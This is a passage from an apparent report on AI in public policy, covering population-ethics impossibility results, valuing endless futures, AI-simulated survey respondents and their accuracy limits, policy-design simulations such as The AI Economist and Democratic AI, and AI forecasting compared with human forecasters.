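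To block the argument, someone must reject one of its two steps. Rejecting the second means preferring the unequal world, though it has less welfare and spreads it less fairly. To reject the first, one might say that a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above 1, and count each life by how far it is above or below that level. Adding the 990 billion people then counts as a loss of 891 billion points. Adding 100 people in torment at −5 counts as a loss of only 600, so on this view it would be better to create the 100 people in torment than the 990 billion with lives worth living.

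*An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) formalizes this kind of difficulty. It proves that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome results: the repugnant conclusion, a preference for creating miserable lives over good ones, or a preference for an unequal population with less welfare over an equal one with more. One of the conditions is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

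Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not avoid every impossibility result in population ethics. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011) proves a further theorem that assumes a weaker condition than avoiding the conclusion. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every candidate ranking leads to some version of the conclusion. If they are right, the repugnant conclusion is no reason to prefer one theory to another.

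Governments may not need to settle which theory of population ethics is right before they act. According to *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics*, the rival theories might all favour the same climate policy, given the facts about climate change. That seems plausible for a policy that prevents enormous harm and barely changes how many people there will be, but it is less plausible for housing, family policy or a barrier that makes room for ten million more people.

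### Futures without an end

If there is no last generation, treating generations equally causes a further problem. Suppose all generations are the same size, and each person alive now can give up one point of welfare so that everyone in every later generation gains a thousandth of a point. At a zero discount rate, the gains add up to infinity, so the sacrifice is worth making, even if each living person has to give up a hundred points.

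Adding up also fails to rank some easy cases. One future gives each generation 5 points for ever, and another gives the first generation 6 and all the others 5. The second is better for someone and worse for nobody, but both totals are infinite. We can fix this by comparing the two futures one generation at a time, but that can conflict with treating generations equally. Consider these two futures:

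- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The second generation is better off in the second future, and nobody is worse off, so that future should rank higher. But each future has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging which generation gets what. If the order of generations doesn't matter at all, the two futures are equally good, which contradicts the first judgment.

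A more modest form of equality allows only a finite number of generations to change places. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that even this form conflicts with preferring improvements if a ranking must also treat very similar futures similarly. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped that last requirement and proved that no formula can give every future a numerical score while respecting both equality and improvements. Such a formula would need a separate gap between scores for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

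Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, show that the result still holds even if, roughly speaking, the formula doesn't have to count improvements that reach only a limited number of generations. Rankings without scores are still possible, and some economists use them, but the ones people can write down leave many pairs of futures unranked.

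Discounting avoids these problems. At 0.5% a year, 5 points a year for ever has a score of about 1,000, and an extra point for the first generation raises it by one. But discounting gives later generations less weight. A finite future avoids the problems without favouring anyone, and humanity almost certainly has one. With Stern's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and the expected total is finite. Britain's 125-year limit also makes totals finite, but it gives no weight to anyone after that.

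### Wants that do not exist yet

The future people's 0.3 points depend on what they will care about. Nobody can ask them, although some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations. The choice between the projects will also influence what they want. Suppose the barrier destroys a beach. People who grow up behind the barrier might rate their own lives at 7.3 and a life by the beach at 6.5. People who grow up with the beach might rate their own lives at 7.2 and a life behind the barrier at 6. Each group would be glad of the choice the public body had made, so the public body can't justify either choice by saying that later people will approve.

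Comparing 7.3 with 7.2 doesn't help much, because the two groups judge their lives by different standards. Using today's values would at least give a single standard, but it could force on later people something they have good reason to reject. A government in 1850 that planned for its great-grandchildren by its own values would have planned for wives who couldn't own property. One partial solution is to prefer choices that later people can reverse. The town could later take the barrier down, but it couldn't bring back an ancient burial ground.

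Uncertainty about later values doesn't justify ignoring later people, and may justify giving them more weight. In a 2020 paper that Freeman and Groom discuss, the economist Antony Millner considers planners who favour different pure rates of time preference but admit they might change their minds. He proves that they should agree about the distant future, and that the most patient view they take seriously will dominate. If they think zero might be right, their long-run pure rate tends to zero.

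Some AI researchers have tried to learn how values change by studying the past. *ProgressGym* (2024) is a set of tests built on nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained on writing from particular periods. Its developers worry that AI systems trained on today's values could entrench today's moral mistakes. The three tests require an algorithm to keep up with changing values, predict the next change, and handle the way AI and human values influence each other. *ProgressGym* also includes two simple kinds of algorithm as a starting point, one that keeps updating and one that projects past trends forward.

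A good score on the prediction task would be useful evidence that moral opinion changes in patterns a machine can detect. But there is only one history to test on, and for most of those nine centuries few people could write, so the models learn much more about bishops and landowners than about the people who worked for them. Accurate prediction also doesn't show whether a change in opinion is progress. Eugenics grew steadily more respectable among educated British and American writers in the decades before 1910. An algorithm that projected the trend might well have predicted that everybody would accept it by 1950, and a government that trusted the prediction would have planned for a consensus that did not exist.

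The task about mutual influence is closest to the public body's problem. Suppose a ministry's AI system predicts that people in 2076 won't care about beaches, and the ministry lets a beach disappear. Children grow up without it and don't miss it. The prediction comes true partly because the ministry acted on it, and its accuracy is no evidence that losing the beach was good for them.

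## Whether AI can simulate how people live and what they want

Nobody can survey the people of 2076. The public body could survey the 20 million people who live in North and South now, but a good survey is slow, and every change to the plans would require another. The public body may be tempted to question AI stand-ins instead, as CVS did. They would form a *simulated population*, a set of AI agents that each answer as a particular person or kind of person would.

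Whether that is good enough depends on what the public body wants to know. A simulation can get a country's average opinion right and still be wrong about almost everybody in it. It can also predict opinions well but predict life satisfaction, which a WELLBY calculation needs, poorly.

### Three ways to build a simulated person

The cheapest method, which researchers call *silicon sampling*, starts from a demographic profile. An analyst tells a language model that someone is a 58-year-old widow who left school at 16 and lives in a fishing town, then asks how she would answer a question. The model has no other information about her, so it fills in the rest from what its training text suggests about people like her.

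Interviews supply much more information. A researcher records the widow talking about her life for an hour or two, puts the transcript into the prompt, and tells the model to answer as she would.

The other method is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published survey results for groups in about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how much the result for a group, such as women over 65, will differ from it. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, it predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84% of the time. A simple statistical model, which assumes that each group differs from the nation by its usual amount, was correct 77% of the time.

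Imam's company sells the model and has not released it, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the result. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did about as well without special training, and better on questions with new wording. But every model in this test received the national result first, so somebody had already run the survey.

### What 85 per cent was a percentage of

In the best-known interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the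 interview.

Reports of the study usually quote a figure of 85%. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) explains that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers, an agent that matches 68 of the 100 scores 85%.

This adjustment is reasonable because we can't expect an agent to predict a woman's answers better than she does herself, but it makes poor predictions look good. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that agents with only demographic profiles scored about 70% on the same scale.

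Park and colleagues have since redone the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and now report the raw percentages. The last column of this table shows each percentage divided by the participants' own consistency.

| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
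| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer scores 75% on the adjusted scale, and using a demographic profile adds almost nothing to that. Combining interviews with survey answers closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers, which is a substantial improvement. The interviews may not need to last two hours, since the interview agents still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. Interviews did better than survey answers on questions about religion, class and well-being, while survey answers did better on political attitudes.

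The agents were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, agents given interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.28. The agents acted too much like someone who cares only about earnings. People may describe their values honestly in a two-hour interview without revealing how they will act when generosity costs them money.

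In the five experiments, the agents distinguished large effects from small ones well. But they typically overstated the effects by a factor of five even when given interviews and survey answers, and by a factor of eight when given demographic profiles. Five experiments are too few to show how general this is, but the result is still a warning for the public body, which has to know how much each project would help.

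Agents can also be wrong about individuals even when their answers look right as a group. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, built agents from interviews with office workers and had the agents judge ideas for new AI products. The agents' answers had about the right spread overall, but they didn't match those of the individual workers. That mismatch wouldn't affect a plain sum of welfare, but it would affect a prioritarian sum, which gives more weight to a point gained by someone who started at 2 than by someone who started at 8.

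Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile after collecting the data. The company claims its simulations are 85% to 99% accurate, according to The Next Web. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing what the figures are percentages of, since predicting the same answer for everybody could score 75%.

Gallup, the American polling company, is testing Simile's method. According to Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel began giving in-depth interviews in autumn 2025, and Gallup compares the answers of the resulting agents with real ones. So far they report only that the simulated answers for the general population came close enough to justify more work, especially on topics the interviews had covered. They give no error figures but promise results in later articles. They call the validation independent, but Gallup is also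 developing new sets of agents with Simile, and Simile advertises a joint waiting list, so detailed figures would be more convincing than the claim of independence. For now, Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

### Sixty-four thousand people in 64 countries

Park's participants were all American, and most of the survey questions concerned their opinions and circumstances. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues ran a test much closer to the public body's problem. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers into a short profile of 46 items, including income, health, religion, trust in government and how free the person felt. They then asked four models to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

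The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT and LLaMA missed by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma, the least accurate, missed by 1.80. Linear regression, a standard statistical method that gives each item in the profile a weight, missed by 1.37.

The regression had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers fitted it to the real satisfaction scores of 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%, whereas the language models saw no scores. A country without a survey would have no scores to fit. An analyst could still apply a regression fitted to other countries, but the study doesn't test this because the researchers divided the people at random, not by country. So the result is good evidence that these models can't replace an existing survey, but weaker evidence about places without one.

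In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used two small, older models to simulate respondents to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Simply averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave a better estimate of a country's answers than any of the simulations did.

An average miss of more than a point sounds disastrous, but it might not matter for a total. If a model rates one person a point too high and another a point too low, the errors cancel, and over 10 million people they could nearly vanish. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found errors that don't cancel:

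- *Unhappy people.* The models were least accurate about people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and most accurate about those between 6 and 8. The regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Any method that plays safe by guessing near the average will miss the people who are doing worst.
- *Countries.* After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, real satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models put most countries within half a point of America, although the profiles named the country. They missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and most of the low satisfaction of Ethiopians and Iraqis.
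- *Income.* Satisfaction rises faster with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones. All four models predicted nearly the same rise in both, which was too small for the first group and too large for the second.
- *What matters to people.* The models gave too much weight to education and to valuing democracy, and too little to feeling free. They correctly predicted that unemployed people would be less satisfied but exaggerated the difference.

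A model with the last of these faults would probably do badly in Kenya, where the Global Flourishing Study found almost no gap in well-being between people with and without jobs.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame the errors on the training text, most of which comes from rich countries. This is plausible, since the errors were smaller in countries where more people use the internet. But countries with little internet access are also poorer, and life satisfaction there may be harder to predict for other reasons.

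### Unicorn voices

The researchers also suspected that the models were relying on how similar things sound. To test this, they made up pairs of circumstances, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and produced fake scientific papers in which one of the pair raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They gave the papers to the models and asked about people in each situation, as well as in five situations that the papers didn't cover and whose wording fell between the two.

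The predictions of GPT and Gemma changed gradually across all seven situations, depending on which end the wording resembled more. If the models had learned only what was in the papers, their predictions would have changed for the two original situations and stayed the same for the other five. Reversing the fake findings reversed the slope, and irrelevant fake papers produced no slope. The pattern was weaker in LLaMA and almost absent in Claude.

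This is good evidence that some models extend a finding to topics that sound similar. It is less clear that this tendency explains their mistakes about real people. Extending a finding can be reasonable: someone who read that dogs make their owners happier might sensibly expect the same of cats. Also, Claude barely showed the tendency but was no more accurate about life satisfaction than GPT.

In a last experiment, the researchers tried to correct Claude's predictions of life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Adjusted for people's circumstances, the predictions had placed all four countries level with the United States or above it, when they were well below. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions. The predictions for all four countries fell, and the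 errors shrank considerably but did not disappear.

The sentence also changed predictions for countries it didn't mention, including those in Latin America. The researchers needed survey results from Africa to write it, and an official without them wouldn't have known that the predictions were too high.

Companies have released much stronger models since this study, which may make smaller errors but don't improve in every respect. Park and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the older GPT-4o and found that the newer model made better use of the interviews and survey answers to correct average answers. But when given only demographic profiles, it made people look more alike than GPT-4o did. Both results concern Americans, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model would predict life satisfaction in Ethiopia.

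### A transfer that looks half as good

Errors like these could easily change the public body's decision. Suppose the cash transfer would raise satisfaction in South by 0.4 points, but the public body's model predicts a gain of only 0.2 because it treats extra income as equally valuable in rich and poor places. Or suppose the model predicts the gain correctly but understates differences between places, and so puts South's current satisfaction at 6 instead of 5. The table shows the increase in each case, in millions, under the prioritarian rule that adds up −1/*w*, with everything else unchanged.

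| Estimate for South | Transfer | Barrier | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of 5, gain of 0.4 (correct) | 0.168 | 0.157 | Transfer |
| Satisfaction of 5, gain of 0.2 | 0.097 | 0.157 | Barrier |
| Satisfaction of 6, gain of 0.4 | 0.124 | 0.157 | Barrier |

Either mistake makes the barrier look better, and much smaller ones would do the same. The ranking flips if the model puts South's gain below about 0.37, or its current satisfaction above about 5.2. South would then lose the transfer because the model underestimated either how much the money would help there or how badly off South already was.

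Halving South's gain affects other rules differently. Without discounting, the plain sum favours the barrier whether or not the gain is halved. With a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the sum narrowly favours the transfer at the full gain, by 5 million to 4.85 million, but halving the gain cuts the transfer's total to 3 million, and it clearly loses. Maximin still favours the transfer.

The error could also go the other way. Park's agents exaggerated effects. If a model did the same and turned South's 0.4 into 0.8, the transfer would come out ahead on the plain sum, by 9 million to 8 million. The public body would have to ask some real people in South to find out which way the model was wrong.

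### Opinions about policies

The public body may want to know which project people would vote for rather than how satisfied it would make them. Pollsters have tested whether AI can predict this more often, mostly in the United States. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four such tests for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. In the most elaborate, they built 1,000 agents from census records, gave them political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 survey respondents, and had GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions for each agent.

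The agents came within 2.1 percentage points of the real figures on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on voting for Congress, which might be as close as a second real poll of the same size would have come. But they missed by 9.2 points on deportation policy, 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, some of which happened after the model's training. In an earlier attempt with simpler agents and an older model, the simulated public came down on the opposite side from the real public on whether to limit zoning rules to allow more homebuilding, and almost none of the agents answered "don't know".

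This pattern makes sense because models have been trained on thousands of polls about Trump, and party loyalty predicts the answers very well. A flood barrier on a particular stretch of coast is more like the zoning question, because it sets local interests against each other and little has been written about it.

Adding agents doesn't improve accuracy much. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 agents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A bigger sample reduces the error due to chance in who gets asked, but it doesn't correct the mistakes of the model all the agents share. Simile's eight billion agents would share those mistakes too.

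Verasight also compared simulated polls with actual votes in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Across 14 races, the simulations typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points. Averages of real polls did somewhat better, missing by 6.4. An election is also one of the easier things to simulate, for the same reasons as Trump's approval.

The Pew Research Center, which does not sell simulations, ran a larger test with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), researchers made an AI twin for each of several thousand people who had answered one of three Pew surveys in early 2026. The twins agreed with each other far more often than real people did. Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between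 the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. All of the twins thought China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real people.

Uniform answers like these would hide the objections that a public body most needs to hear. Even if a fifth of the families in South expected the transfer to cause quarrels at home, the simulated families might well all approve of it.

### Groups, countries and languages

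Simulations can exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. The results were especially poor for Republicans and Black adults, according to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). But Morris and colleagues found that their agents made the parties too similar, pulling both towards an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, roughly twice the error for the whole population, where mistakes about one party partly cancelled mistakes about the other. An analyst therefore can't fix a simulation by shrinking all group differences by a standard amount, and would need real answers from each group to know which way to adjust.

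One of Park's tests suggests where the stereotypes come from. The researchers asked the model the survey questions without telling it anything about the person. Agents with demographic profiles matched these generic answers 75% of the time, and the actual person's answers only 61% of the time. Agents given an interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%, so detail about individuals does make the agents less generic. In a related criticism, a 2025 paper by Angelina Wang and colleagues found that a model told to answer as a member of a group may repeat how outsiders portray the group rather than how its members describe themselves.

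The models also seem to stereotype people by country, making much the same prediction for anyone from Poland, for example, regardless of the other details provided. When Wang gave the models only a person's age, birth year and gender, the simulated country averages had no relationship to the real ones, with a typical correlation of −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised that to 0.52. Further details, such as education or politics, brought no consistent improvement, and the simulations were still almost useless for predicting individuals.

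That expectation may reflect what Poles think or only what people say about Poles, and the two are hard to separate. Wang mentions research which found that people largely agree about the character of different nations, but that their shared view doesn't match the actual traits of the people who live there. A simulation could repeat such a stereotype and look convincing to an official who had heard it too.

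The layout of a question can affect a model's answers. On some questions where a high number meant a negative answer, Wang's models ranked the countries in reverse order. Labeling each end of the scale with words fixed this, so an analyst who notices the problem can easily correct it.

Prompting a model in the local language doesn't guarantee an answer that reflects the local culture. Naous and colleagues (2024) found that multilingual models, and even models built for Arabic, favour Western cultural references over Arab ones when working in Arabic. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with data on values from 107 countries and territories. When no culture was specified, the models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which culture to answer for reduced the errors in most cases but didn't eliminate them.

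Much of the rest of the evidence is in English, including Park's interviews and all of Wang's prompts, even those for respondents in 30 European countries. If people in South think of happiness mainly as harmony with those around them, an agent trained mostly on English text might give their answers an individualist slant, and checking whether the agent sounded natural would not reveal it.

### When a simulation is worth having

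The strongest case for using simulated people is to test a survey before real people take it. Before the public body pays for a survey about the barrier, it could try the questionnaire on a thousand agents. If many of them answered as though "protection" meant policing, the body could change the word. The agents' mistakes would do little harm, because real people would answer the final version. Marlar and Ritter suggest uses of this kind, along with finding hypotheses to test on real people.

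Using simulations is more tempting where no surveys exist, but the case for it is also more doubtful. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that billions of people live in places with little or no data on well-being, sometimes because their governments don't want it collected. Leaving these people out of a calculation could be worse for them than including a rough guess. But the models did worst in poor countries with little internet access, and averaging data from neighbouring countries may give a better guess without a model.

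Cost is a weak reason to replace a survey with AI simulation when a lot is at stake. Morris and colleagues estimate that 15,000 responses from Verasight's panel would cost $65,000 to $70,000. Surveying remote villages would cost more per person, but the barrier's benefits come to £104 billion at the Treasury's price for a WELLBY. A public body that skipped the survey would save very little by comparison and risk choosing the wrong project.

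Officials who run a simulation three times and get the same answer may also mistake that consistency for accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on an economics research blog, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues that repeated a survey about plant-based meat with real people and AI samples in three weekly waves. The AI samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing what people said.

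Park and colleagues say that anyone using simulated people to estimate the size of an effect, or results for a small group, should check the simulation on exactly that. A good score on General Social Survey questions wouldn't be enough for the public body to trust a predicted gain of 0.4 in South. It could check by making a small payment to a few thousand randomly chosen people, comparing their satisfaction with that of people who weren't paid, and seeing whether the simulation had predicted the difference.

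Imam builds a similar check, called an "evidence gate", into the software. It compares the model's adjustments with real answers to some of a survey's questions. If the adjustments don't help, it uses the published figures for the remaining questions. In a trial with an earlier model on a transport company's survey, the gate accepted only 2% of the adjustments. The safeguard is sensible, but it needs some real answers from each new survey.

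Gallup's conditions include proven accuracy for the particular use and clear labels on simulated answers. It also plans to measure how quickly agents go out of date. Stanford HAI adds consent and monitoring, because an agent built from a two-hour interview holds intimate information and can imitate the person who gave it. Park's participants agreed only to academic research, so a ministry couldn't simply use their agents.

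The public body could meet all these conditions in North and South, at some expense, but it can't meet the accuracy condition for the 20 million future people, because there are no real answers to compare with the simulated ones. It should instead treat their gain of 0.3 points as an assumption and work out how wrong that could be before the barrier stops being the better option. If gains and losses are simply added up without discounting, the barrier is better as long as the future people's gain is above 0.15 points.

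## Whether AI can forecast policy outcomes and systemic risks

The barrier's 0.3 points and the transfer's 0.4 are claims about what each project would change. A system can be very good at predicting what will happen without knowing that. Imagine ten years of flood records from 100 coastal towns:

| Towns | With a barrier | Flooded | Without a barrier | Flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the sea | 40 | 8 (20%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
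| Sheltered | 10 | 0 (0%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| All | 50 | 8 (16%) | 50 | 7 (14%) |

A system trained on the bottom row would predict that towns with barriers flood slightly more often than towns without them, because towns build barriers where the sea is dangerous. The prediction is correct, and it helps an insurer who wants to know which towns will make claims. But a minister who took it as advice would stop building barriers, even though exposed towns with a barrier flood far less often than exposed towns without one.

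Estimating how much flood barriers help requires knowing what causes what. An analyst has to know that exposure to the sea affects both where barriers are built and where floods happen, and therefore compare exposed towns only with each other. Even this comparison would overstate the barriers' effect if the towns that built them also had better drains. Economists therefore prefer cases in which chance decided who got a policy, either in a randomized trial or by accident, as when a fund for barriers runs out halfway down an alphabetical list of towns.

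### What AI adds to the usual models

Finance ministries often start with *microsimulation*. They take a survey of several thousand households, calculate each one's taxes and benefits under the old and new rules, and scale up the differences to the whole population. This shows quite accurately who gains when the new rules first take effect, but the simplest versions assume that nobody responds by working more, moving house or rearranging their finances to pay less tax.

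Economy-wide models add some of those responses. They use equations for how households, firms and the government behave, then adjust prices until supply matches demand in every market. Such a model could show that building the barrier would draw workers away from housing construction and raise rents. Its results depend on figures such as how readily workers change jobs, which modellers estimate from past data.

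In climate-economy models like Nordhaus's, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages production. The equation for that damage is the weakest part, because nobody has observed a modern economy on a planet four degrees warmer.

AI can search through more policies than analysts could try by hand, and it can replace fixed equations with simulated people who learn or reason. In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), John Hollywood describes having a language model play people affected by a policy, collect their suggestions, keep the ones that improved the plan, and repeat the process. This produced a more detailed strategy for reducing violent crime than simply asking for one, but he considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

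AI can also gather existing evidence. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that Nesta, a British innovation charity, has tested a tool for this with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. Of the three uses, only this one can directly supply causal knowledge, because it can find existing trials.

### Taxes for an invented economy

The best-known attempt at searching for policies, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), simulates a small world where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The agents use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. An AI planner sets tax rates each year and shares out the revenue equally, learning alongside the agents as they adapt to its taxes.

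In a simpler economy where economists already know the best tax, the planner found it. In the world of houses, it did better than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though high earners had learned to bunch their income into certain years to pay less tax. Its gains over the formula on two measures of social welfare were 8% and 12% with four agents, and 2% and 8.6% with ten.

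Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. A standard estimate from the simulated data was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Past data can mislead even when there is plenty of it, and in this case the estimate missed the effects of trade. When taxes on the most skilled builder rose, that agent bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents earned less.

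The researchers had to choose a measure of social welfare before the planner could start. Their first measure, which they call utilitarian, gives more weight to agents with low incomes, unlike the plain sum described earlier. Their second multiplies productivity by equality. Saez's tax always beat a version of the American federal tax on the first measure and often lost to it on the second. The planner could optimise either measure but could not determine which was right. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the results were not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), includes a similar warning.

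### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid choosing the objective themselves. They had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10. Coins that players put into a common fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided the proceeds among the players. If the proceeds are divided equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so selfish players contribute nothing.

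The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from these imitations. Finally, new groups of real people played under the AI's rule and under a rival rule, voted for one, and played again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everybody | 66.2% |
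| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A human referee, trained for an hour and paid for each vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rule rewarded people for giving a large fraction of what they had and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. But when one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, it only tied statistically with the third rival, getting 47.4% of the vote.

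The researchers also trained a rule on agents that maximised their own earnings, as the agents in *The AI Economist* did. When starting shares were unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less. Overall, 57.2% of players preferred the rule trained on imitations of real people. This result is a good reason to distrust policies tested only on perfectly rational agents.

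A policy can win votes without improving welfare, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. It would also ignore anyone who couldn't vote, including the 20 million future people. Koster and colleagues describe the method as a way to design rules, and reject the idea of an AI government that makes policy by itself.

### Testing a digital twin

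More recent work uses language models to simulate citizens. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates responded to pandemic restrictions. They gave a model ten personas, told it how strict the rules were on a given date, and asked how likely each persona was to do things such as go to work, shop or take public transport. They fitted the answers to a year of Google's data on people's movements, then tested the simulation on ten later dates.

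On average the twin's error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method. These are the errors in percentage points:

| Where people went | Statistical method | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

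The twin did worse than the statistical method in three of the six categories, and its overall lead comes entirely from workplaces, where the statistical method failed badly. Without the workplace category, the twin's average error is 29.4 and the statistical method's is 24.9. With ten personas and ten dates, the result is too fragile to show that language models predict behaviour better.

Much of the accuracy also came from fitting the answers to real data. Without that step, the average error was 78.3. A government trying a completely new policy would have no such data.

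This test, too, measured forecasting rather than the effects of the restrictions. The researchers also asked the twin about other policies. It predicted that 73% of people would have stayed at home under looser rules on one day in April 2020, compared with 93% under the actual rules. Koaik and colleagues say such answers show that the twin behaves plausibly but are not estimates of causal effects.

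### Thirteen thousand graduates and their families

A simulation can help officials without making precise forecasts. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency planners. The researchers' first simulation, of rumours spreading online, stalled because the planners had no way to check it. The researchers then switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony.

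The planners kept noticing people missing from the model. One asked about people with disabilities, and another pointed out that each graduate might bring at least two relatives. The researchers watched the 2025 ceremony and saw that students looking for their families caused the worst crowding. The final version had 13,000 agents, including relatives.

The planners trusted the simulation because its crowd took about 20 minutes to leave under routine conditions, as the real crowd did. In a simulated storm, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The university has adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies, and is reviewing the exit.

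The simulation influenced actual procedures, which few of its kind have done. But it was checked on an ordinary afternoon, and frightened people may behave differently. The study also doesn't show that the new procedures make anyone safer. Li and colleagues think the approach suits recurring problems that officials can monitor, such as managing hospital beds or crowded stations. They are more doubtful about using it for long-term adaptation to climate change, such as the flood barrier.

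### How AI compares with expert forecasters

AI has improved very quickly at forecasting ordinary events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus found that its professional forecasters beat bots in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, though the gap in one contest could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

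The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. According to Epoch AI, the questions are either taken from prediction markets or generated from databases. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up.

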